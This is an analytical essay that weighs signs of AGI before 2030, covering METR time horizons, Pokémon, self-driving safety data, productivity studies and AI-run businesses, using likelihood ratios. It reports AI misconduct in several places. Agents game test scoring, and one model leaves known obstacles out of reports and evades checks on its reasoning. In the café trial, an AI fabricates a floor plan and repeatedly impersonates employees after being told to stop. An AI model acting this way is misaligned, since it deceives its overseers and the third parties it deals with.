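A forecaster might reasonably give METR's trend a 70% chance of holding up this well through 2026 if AGI is coming before 2030, and a 35% chance if it isn't. This likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 20% forecast of AGI before 2030 to 33%. The ratio is no higher because a world with AGI in 2032 would probably look much the same by now. AI's weakness at judgement and real research lowers the forecast again, to about 26% if that weakness had a 55% chance of lasting until now in a world with AGI before 2030 and an 80% chance in one without. Rapid growth during 2027 in the length of OpenAI's research tasks that AI can complete would be stronger evidence for AGI before 2030 than further growth on METR's tasks, because there is less reason to think that developers trained for exactly that work.

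### Playing Pokémon

The video game Pokémon also tests performance on long tasks. A player has to find routes through a large world, manage a team and remember goals over many hours, and the game gives little immediate feedback on whether a plan is working. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three of the eight gym leaders in one version, while an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished a similar version on a livestream.

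Gemini had a lot of help from software written by an independent developer. The software read information from the game's memory and passed it to the model as text, kept a map of the places the model had visited, and let it call on specialised helpers to plan routes and solve puzzles. The first complete run took about 800 hours, while a person usually needs a few dozen. The developer also improved the software along the way after noticing where the model got stuck, so the result reflects the developer's work as well as the model's ability.

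METR found that time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Models' weak visual perception probably explains some of this gap. If screen use improves as fast as coding, it will trail by about two years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found exponential trends in several other kinds of work, including self-driving, though the data were less reliable.

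Wyeth expected Claude to be better at Pokémon if AGI were near, and the models did get better. But improvement was likely whether AGI was four years away or forty, because the internet is full of guides to the game and a developer can get past most obstacles by giving the model another tool. Finishing the game therefore gives a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1. A model that finished an unfamiliar game of the same size in about the time a person needs, seeing only the screen, would be stronger evidence.

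### Staying within instructions

An agent can finish a long task and still be unusable if it goes beyond its instructions along the way. If a test checks only the final result, an agent can get full marks after reading the answer key or using an account it was told to leave alone. METR looks for runs where an agent gamed the scoring, and people review the suspicious ones before METR publishes a time horizon.

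OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of overstepping. Small rates of misconduct matter more as use grows. If an agent oversteps once in a thousand tasks, a company that gives it a thousand tasks has a 63% chance of at least one incident, and some incidents can't be undone. Errors compound here too, but one failure can also do harm outside its own task.

The setback was short, and by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own risk framework. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. It was also better at evading some checks on its written reasoning. A manager who hands over a week's work relies on the report at the end, so these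 faults are serious even in a model that usually finishes the job.

The effect on a forecast depends on the definition of AGI. Wyeth defines it by what a system can do, and a system that can do any intellectual task might still disobey. More capable agents also find more ways round restrictions, so such trouble was likely under both hypotheses and gives a likelihood ratio of about 1. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system that customers can buy, which excludes a model that its developer dares not release. Under that definition, persistent failures to stay in scope are weak evidence for the late hypothesis. If they had a 50% chance of appearing by now in an early world and a 60% chance in a late one, a 20% forecast of AGI before 2030 would fall to about 17%.

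## Self-driving cars

Companies have been trying to make cars drive themselves for much longer than they have been building language-model agents, and a mistake on the road can do harm that nobody can undo. Wyeth thought self-driving vehicles would "maybe" be more common and more robust if AGI were near, and Etzioni had made human-level driving one of his canaries. Wyeth gave no reason, but sceptics of early AGI often make an argument with three premises:

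1. Safe driving requires competence in situations the driver has never met before.
2. AGI requires the same competence.
3. If AI were close to having this competence, driverless cars would already be widespread.

The sceptics add that most adults find driving routine, so if AI can't do it, AI is presumably even further from doing science or running a company.

### Who runs driverless cars

A ride is driverless only if nobody in the car is there to take over. Many "robotaxi" rides have had an employee on board to do so, which makes them much weaker evidence of what the technology can do.

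Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, when it reached 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver, as reported in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (2026).

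By June 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounted for roughly one mile in 15,000. If its mileage grew tenfold every two years, as its rides recently did, it would still account for only about one mile in 270 by the end of 2029. Growth in California, its biggest market, has been slower. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

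Tesla's service in Austin began in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. The first rides without an employee came in January 2026, in a few cars, and observers saw another car following them, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. In June 2026 Tesla extended these rides to the whole Austin area. City officials counted about 50 Tesla vehicles and more than 250 Waymo vehicles there, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026).

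Tesla announced in early September that it had passed a million unsupervised miles (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). Waymo drives that far in less than two days. But Tesla is expanding fast. Texas Public Radio reported in *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) that Tesla had registered more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles in Texas by November, up from 42 in May, though a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet.

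Chinese companies run large services too. Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in a single week in October 2025.

### Crash rates

The best safety data cover the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

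| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal rules require, and include crashes regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so the researchers give more weight to human crashes where Waymo drives most. Waymo's researchers used the same method in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper covering the first 56.7 million miles.

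The study compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so Waymo's advantage over a careful, sober driver is probably smaller. The study also couldn't adjust for the time of day. It assumes that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes. Without the correction for those crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%.

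Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while Waymo had about three. The reduction was even larger for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 15 compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It was smaller for front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where Waymo had 88 compared with an expected 169, perhaps because careful driving does little to stop another driver from hitting the car from behind.

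Waymo did this analysis itself but publishes the underlying data. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom Waymo quotes, thinks the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons and that the consistency between cities supports the conclusions. The results may not extend to other conditions. None of the five areas gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped.

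Tesla's record is much harder to assess. According to Texas Public Radio, Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, whereas Waymo also counts crashes that other people caused. A million miles is also very little, since a car with Waymo's injury rate would have about a 50% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

Waymo's results weaken the premise that safe driving requires competence in unfamiliar situations. A Waymo car that can't interpret its surroundings can stop and contact a remote worker, which will usually prevent a serious crash without the car having solved the problem. Sceptics reply that safety alone doesn't show competence, since a parked car is safe too. A competent driver must also reach the destination and stay out of an ambulance's way, and driverless cars are less impressive at these tasks than at avoiding crashes.

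### The long tail

Most miles resemble ones the system has already driven. The rest contain a huge variety of individually rare events, such as a funeral procession, a flooded street or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Engineers call these the long tail. The table describes an imaginary car that mishandles 1,110 kinds of situation.

| How common | Number of kinds | Each kind occurs once per | Any of them occurs once per |
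|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 10,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| Uncommon | 100 | 1 million miles | 10,000 miles |
| Rare | 1,000 | 100 million miles | 100,000 miles |

Suppose a self-driving car fails about once every 900 miles. If engineers fix its ten most common kinds of failure, it fails about once every 9,000 miles, and if they also fix the next hundred, it fails once every 100,000. The second improvement takes ten times as many fixes, and the cars have to drive a hundred times as far to encounter each kind of failure once. Simulation reduces the driving needed, but engineers can only simulate situations that someone has recorded or thought of.

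Proving that the car is reliable also becomes harder. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once every N miles, engineers need about 3N miles without a failure, because a car that failed once every N miles on average would have only a 5% chance of getting that far. Showing a rate below one failure per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million such miles, which is more than Waymo's total up to June 2026.

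A large fleet meets rare events more often, so Waymo can learn faster than it used to. At 4 million miles a week, it should meet an event that happens once every 100 million miles about every six months. But some rare events affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a substation fire cut power to much of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop and take turns at dead traffic lights, but many of them froze, and the remote workers couldn't keep up. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of an investigation by Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

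Police in Austin described cars that failed to stop for school buses, didn't recognise funeral processions and drove into areas that officers had closed. In May 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, and the company issued a recall. By October it said it had fixed the problem, according to Texas Public Radio. In July the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, raised concerns with developers about cars obstructing emergency crews. It plans to use its enforcement powers if this continues, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

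#### Sutskever and Karpathy

In 2023 Sutskever said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take, and that he kept his AI forecasts grounded by thinking about self-driving cars. His own Tesla looked as if it could do everything, but it still needed to become much more reliable, and he thought language models might be in a similar position. He was right to be cautious about driving, since Tesla took almost three more years to offer its first few rides without an employee in the car.

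Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were still "nowhere near done". He called the deployments minimal. He also said the empty driver's seat was a little deceptive, because companies had in some sense only moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", and more people were involved through remote centres than passengers might expect.

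California's data include 161,824 stops for remote assistance by Waymo's cars in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per hundred rides, according to Hubbard. Even if each stop took 20 minutes of a worker's time and the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, workers would be helping for only about 3% of the cars' driving time. Karpathy was right that people are still involved, but they are not secretly doing most of the driving. But the cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so they did not become more independent over those six months.

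### Is regulation the limit?

A commenter on *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* rejected the premise that competent driving AI would already be widespread, because they thought self-driving had become more of a manufacturing and regulatory problem than a technical one. For example, they claimed that NHTSA lets each manufacturer deploy only 2,500 self-driving vehicles a year, which would prevent broad adoption however good the technology was.

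The federal cap on self-driving cars covers only vehicles that don't meet federal safety standards. Regulators wrote many of these standards for cars with human drivers, so a company that wants to leave out the usual controls needs an exemption, and each exemption covers a limited number of vehicles. NHTSA granted the first commercial exemption for a robotaxi to Zoox in July 2026. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) lists eight standards waived for the Zoox car, including those for windscreen wipers and rear visibility. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, so the cap was still 2,500 a year when the exemption was granted.

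Waymo had thousands of cars on the road before NHTSA granted that exemption. It adds its driving system to cars with ordinary controls, such as the Jaguar I-Pace, so the cap doesn't limit its fleet. The cap may also come to matter less for other companies. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports a federal proposal to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars, and each such change would reduce the need for exemptions.

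Other rules have held companies back. Waymo needed a California regulator's approval to expand to Sacramento and San Diego. Federal rules also require a truck's driver to set out warning devices within ten minutes of stopping on a highway, which a truck with nobody on board cannot do however well it drives. Regulators refused to exempt the trucking company Aurora in 2024. They granted a five-year exemption only in October 2026, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026).

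Texas has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, but in September 2026 Waymo had just over 300 cars in Austin, about 100 in Dallas and just over 50 in Houston, according to Herger's figures. This counts against the commenter's claim, because Texas should have had large fleets years ago if permission were the main obstacle.

Cost probably explains part of the delay. A Jaguar I-Pace sells for at least $57,000, Waymo also pays remote workers and local crews, and the company is not yet profitable, according to GSMinfo. A shortage of cars seems a less likely cause, at least in California, where Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drove in the third quarter of 2026. The flood and the blackout exposed technical limits that more permits or factories would not remove. The commenter was right that the number of cars is a poor measure of the technology, but was wrong about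 the cap and probably underestimated the technical work that remained.

### Driving without AGI, and AGI without driving

Driverless cars could become common without AGI being any closer. Waymo relies on a system built for driving, on maps prepared in advance and on remote staff, and none of these would help AI draft a contract or run an experiment. The system can adapt to another American city, but that is a much smaller step than adapting to another kind of work. In early July, Waymo announced that it would soon start driving without an employee at the wheel in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and by early September it was opening all three to the public (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

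Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, sees a closer connection between self-driving and AGI. When he announced the first rides without an employee in the car, he said that solving "real-world AI" would "likely lead to AGI". If he is right, progress in driving is a better sign of AGI than it looks. But he was recruiting engineers for that work at the time, and the driving record so far doesn't show that driving skill carries over to other tasks.

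AGI could also arrive while driverless cars are still rare. The sceptics' argument that driving is an easy case assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI. The AI systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 had not been taught to drive. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so a model that runs for minutes in a data centre could correctly assess a flooded road and still be too slow to drive. Even with a fast enough model, a company would need years to build the vehicles, test them and get permits.

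Driving matters more under Newman's definition of AGI, which includes physical work, than under the Forecasting Research Institute's, which a system might meet without being able to drive.

The record of self-driving cars so far should barely change most forecasters' estimates of the chance of AGI before 2030. If Waymo's fleet had a 70% chance of growing this much and being this safe by now in a world with AGI before 2030, and a 65% chance in a world without it, its progress raises a 20% forecast to 21%. Cars that could drive anywhere a person can, in any weather, would have been a more informative sign. If they had a 10% chance of existing by now in the first world and a 4% chance in the second, their absence lowers a 20% forecast to 19%. Together, the two observations leave the forecast at about 20%.

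How a system learns to drive would be better evidence of AGI than the number of self-driving cars. A teenager can learn in tens of hours of practice, largely because she already knows what floods, ambulances and police officers are. A general model would have the competence that the sceptics' argument is about if it had been trained mainly on other things, learned to drive from a similar amount of practice, and then coped with an unmapped city and a power cut without remote help. Researchers could run most of this test in a simulator, so forecasters wouldn't have to wait for regulators or car factories.

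## Practical usefulness

Waymo's cars do a taxi driver's whole job, apart from the occasional call for help. Most people who use AI at work still do the job themselves, so it is harder to tell how much the AI contributes. Wyeth thought that if AGI was near, AI would already have been growing steadily more useful, and in 2025 he hadn't found that. A commenter replied that in their field, AI had gone from a handy extra to doing 30–50% of their old work and 50–80% of what new employees used to do.

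Both were reporting impressions, but people also judge usefulness in other ways:

| Kind of usefulness | What someone measures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Impression | Whether users feel faster | People misjudge their own speed |
| Time saved | Hours per task | The saved hours may go into checking or waiting |
| Finished output | Products released | Nobody may want the products |
| Profit | A firm's earnings | Competition may pass the gain on to customers |
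| AI revenue | What customers pay AI companies | Spending can grow faster than the benefit |
| National productivity | Output per hour worked | AI may help with only a small part of the economy |

### Why a gain shrinks along the way

Amdahl's law explains much of the loss between a task and a whole job. If AI helps with a share p of the job and makes that share s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

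In Newman's example, AI makes half of a job ten times faster, so the whole job goes about 1.8 times faster. If checking the AI's work takes up a tenth of the original time, the figure falls to 1.5. The commenter's estimate has a similar limit, because someone who hands 30–50% of their work to AI can work at most 1.4 to 2 times faster, even if the AI takes no time.

The formula also shows why usefulness could rise late:

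| Share of the job AI helps with | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster at its share | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

An AI system that can do four-fifths of a job might make a worker only a few times faster, and the largest gains come when it can do the last few tasks too. Small gains today are therefore weaker evidence against AGI before 2030 than they seem.

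### Time saved on programming tasks

In the best-known trial, AI made programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

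The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

This is a good reason to distrust impressions of usefulness, including favourable ones like the commenter's. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had very high standards. The sample was also small, and the 95% range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

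METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to save time. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One didn't submit tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

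Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time for three of them by 90% and for the other seven by 5%. AI saves about 30% of the developer's time, but if the developer withholds the first three tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took.

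*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the same data. Tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI went 12% faster, compared with 6% for all tasks. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. That suggests modest gains even on promising work, although the analysis can't include tasks that developers never submitted.

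METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The recruiting problem is some evidence too, since people turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI. But the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about how much AI helps them.

### From code to finished software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within a year with the help of AI. Output was measured by the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) that each engineer completed a month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

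Some of that rise might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The company did not assign AI at random, so keen developers may have changed other habits at the same time. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think the benefit grows as people use AI more, and that these methods wrongly treat that growth as a change that would have happened over time anyway.

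The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, though some faults take longer to appear.

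AI raised output by 44% in parts of the code created since 2022 and by 12% in older parts, where the gain might be due to chance. This fits the trial by Becker and colleagues, in which all the developers worked on large, mature projects.

A pull request is only a step toward a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and counted commits, which are small saved changes to a program. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

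Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers didn't calculate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't release software directly. The fair comparison is therefore between 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a large gap.

Demirer and colleagues blame the people who have to review, test and release the extra code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for more human attention. Suppose a stage of production gives equal weight to the code coming in, A, and the human effort, H, and both start at 1. With this elasticity:

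output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI raises the amount of code (A) from 1 to 2.4 and human work (H) stays at 1, output rises by 23%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. These figures assume equal weights, but with other weights there would still be a limit to how much output could grow unless people did more work.

The extra software also attracted few users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet, and the data can't show which.

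According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic reports that each employee ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. In the GitHub data, agents that work alongside developers led to about 8.4 times as many lines of code, but only 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Anthropic's work is very different from the typical GitHub project, but its increase in code could easily come with a much smaller gain in research.

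### Profit, adoption and revenue

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%. That share could hide considerable progress, because it counts a firm the same way whether its gain is 1% or 10%. Competition can also force firms to pass savings on to their customers. But if AI could already replace whole employees cheaply, more firms should have reported an effect on profit.

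AI adoption is growing slowly by one measure. The share of US firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, reaching half of firms would take almost five more years. This measure counts a small restaurant as much as a bank, so the share of workers who use AI could be very different.

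AI companies' revenue has grown much faster. 80,000 Hours puts Anthropic's annual run rate (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) at $47 billion in May 2026. Over the previous five and a half months, revenue had grown at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue would match world output in 2028, so the recent pace is a poor guide to long-run growth.

Growth has already slowed. Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to an unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). It had been $47 billion two or three months earlier, which is a pace of roughly four- to sevenfold a year. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion in September, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). None of these figures comes from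 audited accounts.

What customers spend on AI is still evidence that they find it useful. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, so the company was not simply selling below cost. The price of renting an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by half after December 2025, although much better chips were available.

Spending on AI can rise much faster than what customers get for it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's coding agent rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of only 1.7, so each one cost more than ten times as much in AI fees. The company may still have found this worthwhile, since $856 is a small part of an engineer's monthly pay. But when an AI company's revenue grows this way, the growth reflects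 heavier use more than greater usefulness.

National productivity statistics are probably too coarse to settle the question. The two companies' combined reported revenue is a little over 0.1% of the world's annual output. If every dollar spent on their models produced three dollars of extra output, the gain would be about 0.3%, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could hide.

### Why ten-minute jobs remain

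In May 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI had not taken over the many shorter office tasks. Most emails take a few minutes to write, and language models write fluently, yet billions of people still write their own.

Ho's first reason was that the time horizon was measured on software tasks and may not apply elsewhere. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people took a median of less than two minutes per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI system succeeded just over 40% of the time. Someone who measured progress by chess alone might have concluded in the early 1990s that computers could do tasks lasting hours or days.

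His second reason was reliability. He calculated that requiring success 99% of the time would shrink the one-hour figure to less than a minute. The same rough calculation reduces the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra to about 24 minutes. Even if that estimate is too high, for tasks like those METR uses, this reason is clearly weaker than it was.

The third reason was missing context, which longer time horizons don't fix. Ho looked at emails he had received, such as a request for feedback and a follow-up to an earlier conversation. To answer them, an AI system might need to know what people had said in person, which opportunities interested him and how he liked to write. Giving a system access to his calendar would be easy, but recording his conversations would raise privacy and security problems, and other people would have to accept it.

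A human assistant would need the same information, so part of the problem is access rather than ability. But a good assistant would ask for what was missing and learn the rest over time. Newman thought AGI would need this kind of continual learning. An AI system that has every document and still writes the wrong email is better evidence of a missing ability than one that hasn't been allowed to write the email.

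### Running a shop and a café

Some trials give AI more of the context and control that office software lacks. 80,000 Hours collected these results in July 2026:

| Trial | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations | Graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, while a good human player might make over $60,000 |
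| AA-Briefcase | A month of office work using thousands of untidy files | The best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks |
| Shop in San Francisco | Ran a real shop for about three months | The bank balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 |
| Café in Stockholm | Ran a real café for two months | The bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 |

Performance drops sharply as the work gets messier. On GDPval, where the tasks specify exactly what to produce, the best models went from beating human experts about 40% of the time in September 2025 to beating them almost always. People graded the original answers and AI graded the later ones, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had also preferred the human work, so some of the improvement must be real.

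Andon Labs, which runs the shop and the café, let AI handle nearly everything. In Stockholm, the AI hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold over $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries. But it sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. When it applied for outdoor seating, it made up the floor plan. It impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol licence, and after people told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

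In San Francisco, the system ordered too many toilet seats and put the surplus on sale. More seriously, it did almost no long-term strategic planning. Similarly, the models in the vending machine trial rarely tried to work out how to make the most money.

The losses alone don't show that AI manages worse than people. Many new cafés run by people fail, San Francisco's rents are very high, and nobody gave a human manager an identical shop for comparison. The vending machine game also rewards odd strategies, and some newer models score lower because their developers trained them to avoid ruthless tactics. The invented floor plan and the repeated impersonation are better evidence of worse management, because an ordinary manager would rarely do either.

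Models are improving at this kind of work. In a year, their final balance in the vending machine game rose from about $1,000 to $10,000. But as 80,000 Hours points out, nobody has a common scale for messy and clean tasks, so it is unclear whether the gap in performance between them is closing. A profitable AI-run shop would persuade Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, that AI was getting close to doing whole jobs.

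### The comparison with electricity

Perhaps the gains are small mainly because firms have not yet reorganised their work. In 2025 a LessWrong commenter argued that there was no hard evidence of electricity's economic usefulness until the 1920s. That was about forty years after the first power stations opened. Factory owners at first used one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that their steam engine had turned. The larger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the flow of work.

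Computers are a more recent example. He and colleagues cite research showing that firms' large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where the firms also changed how they worked, trained people in new skills and let more of them make decisions.

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman, by contrast, suggested that inertia may be a sign of inflexible AI. A firm can hire a new employee without redesigning itself, and the employee, unlike an electric motor, can look around a factory and work out where they would help most. He therefore expected increasingly flexible AI to get around barriers to adoption.

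The software company offers a partial test, since its managers were keen, it put no limit on AI use and it employed professional programmers. Developers' output kept rising for at least nine months after they started using AI, which suggests that they were adapting to it, as factories did to electricity. But the company reorganised much of its reviewing within a few months of setting the target, so a delay of decades seems unlikely in software, though hospitals and government offices may take far longer.

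The café's mistakes are harder to explain by firms being slow to reorganise, because it had no old routines to replace and no managers resisting change. The AI was in charge from the beginning and still ordered eggs that nobody could cook. Slow reorganisation can account for weak profits in large companies, but the faults in the shop and the café support Newman's explanation that AI is still not flexible enough.

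But Newman's explanation is about AI in 2026. An inflexible system could have a much more flexible successor by 2029, so the forecast depends on how fast AI's usefulness is growing as well as on how useful it is now.

### Whether the trend favours early AGI

Wyeth had good reason to put more weight on the trend in usefulness than on its level. The level depends heavily on how long people have had to adopt AI, and it would probably be modest in 2026 whether AGI was coming in 2029 or 2045. If usefulness had stayed flat while models kept setting benchmark records, that would have been stronger evidence than a low level that the records meant little.

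By late 2026, the benefit of AI tools in programming had started to rise. In the GitHub study, each generation of tools increased coding activity, and the effect on releases grew from 10% with autocomplete to about 30% once developers added agents that work alongside them. METR's two trials point the same way, though both have large uncertainty.

Part of this growth may come from people learning to use AI, which would be weaker evidence about future models. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each new model at the software company. As a check, they pretended that a model had come out in August 2025, when none had, and found an effect as large as those of the real releases. So their data can't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains on GitHub followed the timing of major model releases, which suggests that better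 models did contribute. The vending machine results also support this, because the scores rose without any human user having to learn anything.

A forecaster might give a clear rise in usefulness during 2025 and 2026 a 90% chance if AGI is coming before 2030 and a 65% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio of 1.4 raises a 20% forecast to about 26%. A flat trend would have lowered it to about 7%. If Wyeth's disappointment in 2025 had lasted, it would therefore have changed the forecast much more than the improvement does.

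The poor results on messy work cancel most of the increase. If AI had a 60% chance of still managing a shop and a café this badly in mid-2026 if AGI arrives before 2030, and a 75% chance if it doesn't, the forecast falls from 26% to about 22%. The trend now slightly favours AGI before 2030, but mostly because of gains in programming that much of the rest of the economy has yet to match.

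## How the signs combine, and how forecasters responded

AI's progress at programming accounts for much of its growing usefulness and much of METR's time-horizon trend. A forecaster who raises their estimate because of the trend, then raises it again by the full amount because of usefulness, partly counts that progress twice.

### Five signs or one

A forecaster can multiply likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent under each hypothesis. This means that if she already knew whether AGI was coming before 2030, seeing one sign would not change her estimate of whether another would appear. Otherwise, the ratio for the second sign has to take the first into account:

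ratio for A and B = [P(A | early) / P(A | late)] × [P(B | early and A) / P(B | late and A)]

If A makes B nearly certain under both hypotheses, the second factor is close to 1 and B adds almost nothing.

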